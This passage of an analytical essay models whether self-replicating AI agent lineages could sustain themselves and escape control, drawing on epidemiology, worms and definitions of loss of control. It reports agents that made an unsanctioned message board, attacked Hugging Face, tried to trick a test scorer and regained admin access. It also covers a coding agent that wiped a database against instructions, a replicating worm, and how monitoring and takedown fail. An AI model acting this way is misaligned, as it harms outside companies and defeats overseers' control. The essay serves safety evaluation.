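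Agents have since become cheap enough to run that such a sum could support a large population of them. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) put the cost of using that model as an engineer at under $6 an hour. At $6 an hour, $200 million a year would keep about 3,800 agents working around the clock. Qu and colleagues cite a cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, at about $1 an hour, which would raise the number to about 23,000.

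Agents have also become much better at lawful work. When METR made its estimate, fraud was an obvious way for agents to earn money because they could do few paid jobs well. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour on average, so an agent that cost $6 an hour and took as long as a person would break even if clients paid for 27% of its hours. Many agents work faster than people, which would lower that share. Lawful work would also attract less police attention, although Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue might still turn to crime if crime paid better.

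### What break-even measures

Break-even is easier to measure than closure or a growth factor, because evaluators need only an agent's accounts and a full list of its costs. But the accounts have to cover a long period or many copies of the agent. For the agent with an average surplus of $2 a day and a standard deviation of $20, a 30-day test has a margin of error of about $7 a day. To tell whether that agent was making or losing money, an evaluator would have to observe it for more than a year, or observe 13 independent copies for a month.

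An agent's profitability can also change with market conditions, even if the agent stays the same. If the price of inference halves, an agent that was losing money might become profitable. If a hundred similar agents enter its market, a profitable agent could start losing money. Evaluators should therefore report the prices they used and repeat the calculation as prices change. They should also count anything the owner provides for free, such as a home computer or an existing customer account, as one of the agent's costs.

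A self-funding agent still depends on customers, hosting companies and payment services, much as an animal that finds its own food still depends on plants. Its income lets it buy what others produce but doesn't show that it could replace any of it, so an agent with a million dollars may be no closer to industrial self-sufficiency than one with ten dollars.

An earnings test also misses agents that take computing power without paying for it. Guan and colleagues' worm would score zero for income, but it would trivially meet Qu and colleagues' condition because its costs were also zero. A developer that relied only on an earnings threshold would rate that worm as less of a concern than an office shop selling soft drinks at a small profit.

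## Population growth: when copies are made faster than they are lost

A worm that has no expenses can still die out, because owners patch, wipe and throw away the machines it runs on. It lasts only if it gains machines at least as fast as it loses them. Epidemiologists summarize this comparison with the reproduction number, R, which here means the average number of new units that one unit adds before it stops running.

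### The threshold

Suppose each unit makes one attempt per period to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ units on average. In each period, a fraction μ of the units fail, run out of money or get shut down. This fraction is the takedown rate. A unit then adds κ*q* units per period and lasts 1/μ periods on average, so

*R* = κ*q*/μ

The population should grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Qu and colleagues use essentially the same condition for level 3 of their scale.

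Suppose each unit of an agent attempts to copy itself once per period, and 10% of attempts succeed, adding two units each. Each unit then adds 0.2 units per period on average. If owners and cloud companies remove 30% of units per period, R is 0.67, and 100 units shrink to about 35 after ten periods. If they remove only 10%, R for the same agent is 2, and 100 units grow to about 259.

R doesn't measure how fast a population grows or shrinks. If additions and losses in the growing case were both ten times slower, R would still be 2, but the population would take about 70 periods to double instead of seven. Defenders would have much longer to respond, so an evaluator needs the growth rate as well as R.

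### Chance and uneven spread

Averages can mislead when a lineage is small, because the founder may fail before it adds anything. Let *s* be the probability that one founder's line eventually dies out. If the founder adds *n* units, its line dies out only if all *n* of their lines do, which has probability *s*ⁿ. If *n* follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that happen at a steady rate, averaging over *n* gives

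*s* = e^(*R*(*s* − 1))

According to *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution of such an equation, and extinction is certain if R is 1 or less. If R is 1.5, *s* is about 0.42, so a lineage that starts from a single unit would still die out about 42% of the time, even though R is well above the threshold.

With several founders, the probability that every line dies out is the product of the lines' individual extinction probabilities, as *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* shows for outbreaks with several initial cases. For ten founders, this probability is only about 1 in 6,000. But the calculation requires the lines to be independent. If one patch locks them out of every machine they use, ten founders may be little more likely than one to leave surviving copies.

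The Poisson model also assumes that units differ only by luck. In practice, some will run for longer or have more machines within reach. *Quantifying the future risk of dengue under climate change in Japan* uses a formula that allows for this:

*s* = (1 + *R*(1 − *s*)/*k*)^(−*k*)

Here *k* measures how evenly the additions are spread. A small *k* means that most units add nothing and a few add many. A *k* of 1 is the natural choice for a unit that adds others one at a time and is equally likely to fail at any moment, so it fits the basic model better than the Poisson distribution does. For an R of 1.5, the results are very different:

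| How evenly units add others | One founder's line dies out | All ten founders' lines die out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 42% | 0.02% |
| *k* = 1 | 67% | 1.7% |
| *k* = 0.1 | 93% | 50% |

*Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* found the same effect in a simulated epidemic. Over 70% of outbreaks that began with one case died out within 120 days, although R was 2.12 and nobody took measures against the virus. If the number of people each case infects followed a Poisson distribution with the same R, only about 17% of outbreaks would ever die out.

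AI agents may spread things just as unevenly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an attack passing between agents in simulated populations and found that a few agents did most of the spreading. The three most prolific infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly. In one run, a single founder's line contained 20 of the 23 infected agents. The attack infected existing agents rather than starting new ones, so this is only indirect evidence about replication. But if replication is similarly uneven, an evaluator who watches five founders fail learns little about whether a sixth will.

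A lineage with an *R* below 1 can still produce several units before it dies out. Counting the founder, it contains 1/(1 − *R*) units on average over its whole life, so an *R* of 0.9 gives ten. Epidemiologists call such outbreaks self-limited. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* describes how imported cases start them and each chain then ends by itself. If a criminal released ten new founders every week, a population with an *R* of 0.9 could last for years, but it would depend on those releases throughout. An evaluator who sees a stable population should therefore find out how many of its units came from outside.

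### When success depends on the size of the group

In the basic model, R does not depend on the number of units, because a population ten times as large has ten times as many additions and ten times as many losses. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drop this assumption because agents can work together. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which agents built a message board, shared what they had discovered about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other companies' systems.

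Animals can do better in groups. In 1932, for example, Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In a strong Allee effect, cooperation matters so much that a population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is above it. Crawley and Tanaka show how AI agents could have such a critical size.

The argument starts with a group of *N* agents that makes one joint attempt per period, with a probability *p*(*N*) of success. A success adds κ*N* units, and the group loses μ*N* units whether or not the attempt succeeds. The group should therefore grow if *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ.

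The next step is to work out how *p*(*N*) depends on *N*. Crawley and Tanaka treat adding units as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Some opportunities need a deeper search than others. They assume that each extra level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. But each level also multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work required grows exponentially with depth. If *N* agents share the search and pool their discoveries, they do *N* times as much useful work, which buys a modest increase in depth. The result is

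*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a group that evaluators have tested, *N*₀ is the size of that group, and β is the "collaboration gain". Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

*N*(critical) = *N*₀ ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that a joint attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The group needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, so its R is only 0.5, and the laboratory would see it decline. The collaboration gain is small, at 0.035, so doubling the group to 32 agents raises the success rate only to 12.2%. But the rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, nearly five doublings from 16, and any larger group of the same agents should grow.

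If this is right, a safe result for a small group of agents is only weak evidence that a large group is safe. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16 agents. They recommend that laboratories increase the size of deployments gradually and measure how success changes. They also recommend that laboratories repeat this for each new model, because more capable agents would have a lower critical population.

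#### What the prediction assumes

The figure of 463 depends on six assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the group grows.
- A successful attempt adds units in proportion to the size of the group.
- Machines and other resources don't run short.
- A unit in a large group is no more likely to be shut down than a unit in a small one.
- Each extra level of search solves the same fraction of the remaining cases, at an exponentially rising cost.
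- Useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Only the last two have any experimental support, all of it from other tasks. One study found that the success rate on a software task rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. Crawley and Tanaka also fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security benchmark. It fitted reasonably well, but so would many other curves, because there were only three points. The fitted collaboration gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. As the gain rises across that range, the critical population in the example falls from about 1,780 to 88.

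Crawley and Tanaka tried other relationships between a group's size and its useful work. Each row uses the same collaboration gain as the original example.

| How useful work changes as the group grows | Groups that should grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | Above about 463 |
| More slowly than the number of agents | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a communication bottleneck | Above about 550 |
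| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

The second assumption is harder to defend. It holds if one discovery lets every agent in the group add more agents at the same time. If a success instead yields a fixed amount of computing power, a larger group gains no more from it than a smaller one, while losses grow with the group's size. Such a group would eventually stop growing, however well its members worked together.

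The takedown rate matters even more. If it doubled, the group in the example would need a 40% success rate, and the critical population would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. If it halved, the 16 agents in the laboratory would already be at the threshold. Larger groups are probably easier to notice, so assuming a constant takedown rate may overstate the likelihood of growth.

The model also tracks averages, which hide the risk of relying on a single joint attempt. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 20%, which fits the example. A group of 500 is above the critical population, but its attempt fails about 80% of the time, and the group then shrinks to 400, which is below the critical population. The average grows only because the few groups that succeed nearly double. A typical group would need nearly 8,000 agents to break even. Making many small attempts instead of a few large ones would reduce this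 problem.

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't claim that today's agents are near a critical population. The argument that such a population could exist is convincing, but the number 463 is only an illustration.

### Copying errors

So far, every copy has been as capable as the unit that made it. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out what happens when copying introduces errors. If a copier gets each of *L* letters wrong with probability *u*, the chance of a perfect copy is

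*Q* = (1 − *u*)^*L* ≈ e^(−*uL*)

Suppose the intact sequence makes σ times as many copies as the damaged versions do. It remains in the population only if

σ*Q* > 1, or equivalently *uL* < ln σ

Above Eigen's error threshold, copying errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them. With one error per 10,000 letters and a tenfold advantage for the intact version, a sequence reaches this threshold at about 23,000 letters. A population of longer sequences might survive, but it would lose the information in the original sequence.

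A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 144 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. At the same error rate, every copy would contain about 14 million errors. Computers avoid this by comparing a short checksum of the original file with one of the copy, and copying the file again if the two differ. The error rate is then so close to zero that the threshold places no practical limit on the size of the weights. Unlike a virus, a lineage that uses an open-weight model can also download a clean original.

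Hintze's tiny language model wrote out its offspring's program instead of copying a file, so it had no such protection. Of 60 offspring, 17 could not reproduce, so each program would have to write about 1.4 others on average to maintain the population.

#### Notes, tools and settings

Agents rewrite their notes, tools and settings as they work, so errors can enter them even when copying is exact. Qu and colleagues warn that small mistakes in an agent's output can build up, and that an agent that updates its memory or strategy may lose abilities.

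Eigen's condition still applies if *Q* means the share of new units that inherit a useful note intact. Suppose units with a certain note create three times as many new units as those without it. The note will last if more than a third of new units inherit it correctly, even if the rest garble it. If the note gives an advantage of only 5%, over 95% of new units have to inherit it correctly. Sloppy copying would therefore remove many small improvements but preserve the few that give a large advantage.

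The condition also leaves out repair. Unlike a gene, an agent can check its information against the world. If an address in its notes is wrong, it can try the address, fail and correct it. Errors didn't overwhelm the useful information in the notes that Zhou and Freeman's agents inherited, but six generations is a short test, and the agents got immediate feedback on whether the device worked. A false belief about what customers want might last much longer.

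Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines helps explain which errors stop reproduction. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a machine with a core that does the copying and an extra module that does something else. Damage to the core leaves the machine unable to reproduce, while a change to the extra module can pass to its descendants. In an AI agent, the core would be the weights, the harness and the copying instructions, and the extra module would include its notes on customers or hardware. An agent can copy the core exactly and let the notes vary, so its descendants can try new things with little risk of losing the ability to reproduce.

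### Natural selection

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and a difference in how many offspring the variants leave, but it does not require genes. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 that AI could soon meet these conditions. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which whatever spreads best becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it.

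Their best evidence that software can evolve without a breeder comes from Tierra, a simulation from more than 30 years ago in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites appeared that relied on other programs for some of their copying. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Nobody had programmed any of these strategies. Tierra was built for self-copying programs, though, so it is good evidence about what happens once copying is easy but much weaker evidence about whether AI agents will reach that point.

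Müller and his co-authors also think AI could evolve faster than organisms. An agent can write what it has learned into the notes or weights that its copies inherit, and it can borrow code from unrelated systems, so it doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation to happen by chance.

HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that any imperfect attempt to stop reproduction favours the variants that escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders reduce R to 0.5 for 999 units, but one variant has an R of 1.2. After ten generations, the 999 would have about one descendant in total, while the variant would have about six on average. Under the Poisson model, the variant's line would die out about 69% of the time. But a larger population would contain more variants, and defenders would need every variant's line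 to die out.

#### The case against

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolution produces selfish creatures only under certain conditions, and that what matters most is who controls reproduction. People have bred dogs to be friendly, and companies select AI models for being helpful and obedient. Müller and his co-authors consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code, a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry classes it as breeding because its human designers chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

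Müller and his co-authors object that nobody is in charge when thousands of people modify and share open-weight models. Boudry replies that nobody was in charge of dog breeding either, but it was still breeding, and that the variety in people's tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type. This reply works as long as people choose which versions to copy, so it doesn't cover a worm, whose copies multiply according to how many machines they reach.

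The two sides also disagree about the effect of greater intelligence. Müller and his co-authors expect AI selected for cognitive ability to become harder to control, unlike cows bred for milk. Boudry points to chess computers, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent that is better at running servers is also better at keeping itself running.

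Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite replication experiments as evidence that the ecosystem scenario is close. They describe Palisade's experiment as unauthorised self-copying, but its agents were following instructions, so it is evidence of capability and not of selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes the more basic objection that a deployed language model's success does not feed back into its reproduction. A gene's future depends on how well it does, but whether a model succeeds in deceiving someone has no effect on its future spread.

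That is true of a chatbot, but it would stop being true of a lineage whose copies inherited notes of differing quality. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such lineages exist yet. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich concede in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller and his co-authors accept that AI still depends on people for maintenance. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), both sides think the debate about AI risk has focused too much on human-level intelligence.

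Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose checking an AI system for five properties: creating new copies, passing on notes or tools, a way for these to change, pressure that favours some versions, and access to outside resources. The list is a sensible way to find systems that might evolve, but a system with all five properties and an R of 0.1 would die out long before selection had much effect.

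### Two worms from before AI

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to AI that has escaped breeding by humans, and notes that they have caused no lasting catastrophe in decades. Two well-documented worms show how populations of copies grow and decline.

Code Red spread across the internet on 19 July 2001. David Moore, Colleen Shannon and kc claffy monitored a large block of unused internet addresses and counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours. The number doubled about every 37 minutes in the early stages. At that pace, one infected machine would become 359,000 in just over 11 hours, so exponential growth describes most of the outbreak well.

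Each infected machine was then adding about 1.1 others per hour. If owners had taken a day to clean a machine, R would have started at about 27. R fell steeply within hours because the worm ran out of uninfected machines, even though its code hadn't changed. The worm's author had set it to stop spreading at midnight, so the defenders did little to cause its sudden halt.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines. Defenders soon took over the internet addresses it used to receive commands, and its operators abandoned it. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. If the worm peaked at five to ten million machines, as common estimates suggest, its population shrank by only about 24% to 32% a year. Its R was below 1 for most of that time, but it still survived longer than many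 of the computers it had infected.

Neither worm could reason, earn money or make any part of the machines it ran on. Both would fail every test of closure, yet each spread further than any AI agent has in an experiment. Their history supports Boudry's view that defenders usually adapt before a worm does catastrophic damage. It gives weaker support to his inference that defenders would also adapt to AI, because neither worm could look for a new route when owners closed the old one, and Conficker's later versions came from its human authors.

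### Measuring R in a test

R is the most direct measure of self-sustained spread, because we can calculate it from the copies a lineage adds and loses, without a theory of how it does either. But R also depends on the environment, so a developer can't publish a single R for a model as it might publish a score on a coding test. The same agent could have an R of 3 among neglected household devices and 0.1 on a well-run company network, and a software patch could change both figures overnight.

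Even within one test, the result depends on when the evaluator measures it. Every unit except the founders was added by exactly one other unit, so in a completed test with one founder and 20 copies, the 21 units added an average of 20/21, or 0.95, copies each. This average is below 1 in any completed test, however fast the lineage grew, because the last units had no time or no targets left. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoids the problem by reporting R separately for agents infected early, when most of the population was still uninfected.

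Sandbox tests also can't measure the real takedown rate. In most replication tests nobody removes any copies, so μ is zero and the formula for R has no finite value. Some researchers choose a rate themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent is running. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, assumes that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle and also tries 50%, but neither rate comes from observing real defenders. An infection lasts 20 cycles on average at the lower rate and two at the higher one, so R could differ by a factor of ten.

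An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reporting the takedown rate that would stop the lineage from growing. Guan and colleagues' worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, growing by an average of roughly 55% a day. To cancel that growth, owners would have had to take back about 35% of the infected machines every day, and more at the start, when many vulnerable machines remained. The figure still applies only to that network, but a security team can compare it with its own records.

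Owners of computers infected with Conficker responded far more slowly than that, although they had little reason to hurry once the worm had stopped receiving commands. They would probably respond faster to a worm that slowed down their computers or stole their money. Security companies that clean up infected machines are better placed than AI developers to measure how much faster.

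## Dependence on people and control by people

The Conficker worm could not run without the computers it infected, and their owners could have removed it at any time. Most of them didn't know about it, and it lasted for years. A process can therefore depend completely on things people own and still continue when almost everyone would prefer it to stop.

Ignorance is only one reason why people keep supplying such a process. A cloud company may suspect that a customer is a rogue agent but still want the customer's money. The owner of an infected TV box may know about the infection but see that cleaning one box out of a million changes nothing. A company that thinks AI development is going too fast may keep developing AI because it expects its rivals to do the same.

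A process can also be under human control without depending on people. For example, a data centre with its own solar panels and repair robots could run for years without human work, but its owner could still stop everything running in it by opening one circuit breaker.

Whether an agent's dependence on people lets them control it depends partly on how many things it needs and how many suppliers offer each one. Suppose an agent needs a server, a payment service and an email account, each from a single company, and each company has a 50% chance of cutting the agent off. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one cuts it off is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Now suppose the agent needs only a server and can rent it from any of three such companies. It goes without a server only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

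If *n* suppliers each decide independently to cut off an agent with probability *p*, the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* when it needs all of them and *p*^*n* when it needs only one. Adding suppliers therefore makes the agent easier to stop in the first case and harder in the second. Real companies don't decide independently, because they share warnings and obey the same laws. This helps most with stopping the agent when it needs only one supplier, since a single court order could make all of them cut it off.

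### What the definitions of loss of control require

If loss of control required self-maintenance, a test of replication could rule it out. None of the main definitions has that requirement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists ARA as one of seven relevant capabilities, with others such as deception and persuasion. It adds that a system that actively undermines oversight would have to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down. A system could do that by copying itself or by deterring the people who might intervene. If it relied on deterrence, it could still depend on its operator to pay for electricity.

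The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses a much lower threshold for loss of control, which is losing the ability to reliably direct a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, point out that some AI products may already meet it, citing a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. The user could not reliably direct the agent, but regaining control was easy.

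Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then graded these by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Must the AI maintain itself? |
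|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, but it may have to survive shutdown attempts |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Stix and colleagues, "deviation" | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | No |
| Stix and colleagues, "bounded" | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | No |
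| Stix and colleagues, "strict" | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | No, extinction would be permanent even if the AI failed a week later |

Persistence is the closest of these ideas to the question of whether people can stop a process. It covers both stopping the AI from doing more harm and interrupting the harm it has already started. If an AI system released a pathogen, people might switch the system off within an hour, but the epidemic would continue, and it would then be the self-sustaining process.

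The grading doesn't measure persistence separately. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales, so each scenario gets the same score on both. Their graph couldn't accurately place a worm that did little damage but resisted removal for a decade. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is too uncertain to price.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* likewise excludes cases where people hand over decisions to AI. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. That rating covers systems released up to mid-2025, before Guan and colleagues' worm and Palisade's experiment. Newer replication results might raise the rating, but they would cover only one way of losing control.

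### When the self-sustaining process is an economy

These studies leave out the cases that most clearly show the difference between dependence on people and control by people. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a possible future he called the "production web". Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do grow faster. They increasingly sell to each other, until a network of automated firms produces materials, machines and energy mainly for its own use. People find the network too complicated to understand and too profitable to stop, and it eventually uses up resources they need to live.

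No AI system in this story has to copy itself, escape or resist shutdown. Critch argued that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular participant. If one firm's directors pulled out, a competitor would take over its customers, much as a cell replaces a worn-out enzyme. An evaluator could test every model in the network, find no dangerous behaviour, and miss the process.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that institutions have a reason to take people's interests into account because they need people. Governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, the reason weakens, and people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version, in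 which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford to meet their basic needs. It notes that no single agent or defining event causes this.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a falling share of human input is a warning sign of people losing control of a process, as well as of the process becoming self-sufficient. But the share is only a rough guide to control, because a small contribution can give people a lot of leverage if it is hard to replace quickly. A few hundred dockworkers, for example, can close a port that serves millions of people.

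One objection is that people would still own the firms and make the laws. If a firm's AI managers really served its owners, the owners could ask them whether the economy was heading for disaster and then vote for limits. This makes the production web less likely, but knowing about a danger is not always enough to prevent it. Fishing fleets have destroyed fisheries that every captain wanted to preserve, because a captain who held back would have left the fish to the others.

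*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one. It points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because AI companies need customers, functioning power grids and political permission to build. If millions of people lost their incomes, sales would fall and governments would come under pressure to intervene, perhaps long before people had lost the power to do so.

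Gradual disempowerment is also hard to tell apart from ordinary economic change. For example, machines took over most farm work in rich countries without making voters less powerful. Both accounts describe a plausible way of losing control without a replicating agent, but neither gives a numerical measure of how far the process has gone.

### Bitcoin and a large corporation

Bitcoin and large corporations are useful comparisons because people do the work in both, but no single person can end either. Bitcoin is a digital currency. People called "miners" keep its records by running computers in return for new coins and fees. It kept running after its inventor withdrew around 2011. In a large corporation, a chief executive who tried to close a profitable business would probably lose the job to someone who would keep the business open.

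Bitcoin gives miners a strong reason to stay when others leave. It issues new coins at a fixed rate and adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks, so if half of the mining power disappears, each remaining miner soon earns about twice as many coins for the same work. When China banned mining in 2021, it had close to half of the world's mining power. The world total roughly halved, then recovered within about six months as miners moved or others expanded.

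The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when American prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in March 2002. Clients left because they didn't want a disgraced auditor, and each departure gave the others more reason to leave. The firm stopped auditing public companies within six months. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

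A lineage of agents that rents servers could resemble either case. If one cloud company bans it, the others may gain a customer, as Bitcoin's remaining miners gained coins. But if a ban makes the lineage's customers distrust it, its income could collapse everywhere. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the currency's own rules. But if all the copies share one wallet with their developer, the developer can empty it and stop them from paying their bills.

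### A test for control

A claim that people could stop the process is too vague to check unless it says which group could do so, by what action, within what time and at what cost. Stopping the process means pushing its reproduction number below 1 within that time and keeping it there. For an agent that never copies itself, it means ending the agent.

| Process | Who could stop it | Action | Time | Main cost |
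|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on one rented server | The cloud company | Close the account | Minutes | One customer's rent |
| Conficker | The owners of the infected machines | Clean or replace them | Years, in practice | A little of each owner's time |
| Arthur Andersen | American prosecutors | Bring charges | Under six months | Tens of thousands of jobs |
| Bitcoin | Many governments together | Ban mining and trading | Unknown | Enforcement, and holders' losses |

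Each owner could stop Conficker on their own machines with little effort, but there were a huge number of owners and they had no way to act together. A small group could stop Arthur Andersen, though doing so meant large losses. A single rating for "difficulty of shutdown" would not show whether the difficulty came from the losses involved or from the need to coordinate many people.

The time needed to stop the process includes noticing it, deciding to act, acting, and waiting for it to die out. The wait can be the longest part. A population that loses a fraction μ of its units per day and has a reproduction number of *R* shrinks by a fraction of about μ(1 − *R*) per day. For example, if defenders reduce *R* to 0.5 for a lineage of 1,000 units that loses 10% of its units each day, the lineage shrinks by 5% a day and takes about 135 days to fall to one unit.

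Delaying action prolongs the decline. A lineage that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, so a month spent deciding would add another 135 days to the decline, even if the action worked just as well on the larger population. It might well be less effective, because the extra copies could be in more places.

Whether a group is willing to act often depends on how much harm the action would cause. No government would cut off a city's electricity to remove a few hundred copies. The evaluator should therefore name the least harmful action that would work and who would bear the harm.

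### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the test's automated scorer.

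These agents depended on OpenAI for almost everything. OpenAI ran the models on its computers, launched the agents in its test, and hosted the software server that held the message board. The agents recruited one another to the board, but the recruits were agents that OpenAI had launched. Their reproduction number was probably zero if we count only new agents that other agents started.

The information they left behind lasted longer. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the server in early July, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Abilities therefore passed from one group of agents to another without any agent having to survive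 in between.

The dates show who could have stopped the activity, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
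| 12 July | Many agents' runs end at once, for reasons METR could not determine |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI could have ended the activity at any time, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the server failure in early July didn't know how significant the message board was. Hugging Face had good reason to stop the attack but could only protect its own systems. Nobody was both able and willing to stop the agents in time, so they were beyond human control for several days even though they depended almost entirely on one company.

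Whether this case counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It does under the EU Code, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models, but not under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could regain control by stopping the runs. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it would probably be a "deviation" unless the damage reached about $1.4 billion, the threshold for their "bounded" category.

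The events of 5 July show why the test for control includes keeping the process stopped. Taking the server offline interrupted the agents, but OpenAI then restarted the tests with a model that had learned to look for such channels and with tasks that no agent could complete honestly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the later board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Removing those tasks might have done more to keep the process stopped than removing the board.

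The endings on 12 July were close to an accidental removal test. They included all the central coordinators that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the agents may have been giving it up anyway.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their counts are approximate because they had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI's response was outside the investigation's scope, so the account of what its staff knew comes from the company itself.

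### A 30-minute limit on decisions

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This specifies the group, the action and one part of the time, which is how long staff can take to decide.

In the summer, the delays came from noticing the problem and deciding whether to act. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A faster off switch would have made no difference in June, because the staff who could have asked for a halt thought it unnecessary.

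Under the new rule, a population growing at Code Red's initial rate would increase by about 75% between the alert and the halt. That is still manageable if the population starts small.

The rule's value depends on what staff may call a false positive. On 27 June they correctly found that the alert came from a security test, where attacks on software are normal. If identifying the test is enough to clear an alert, the same mistake could happen again. The rule also applies only after a monitor raises an alert.

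OpenAI can halt only the jobs that it runs and has identified. It found the last version of the model family four days after it had stopped training and using the main one. A halt would not affect copies running elsewhere or a worm like Guan and colleagues', which used an open-weight model on captured machines. OpenAI's entry in the "who could stop it" column would be blank for such a worm.

### What biology contributes

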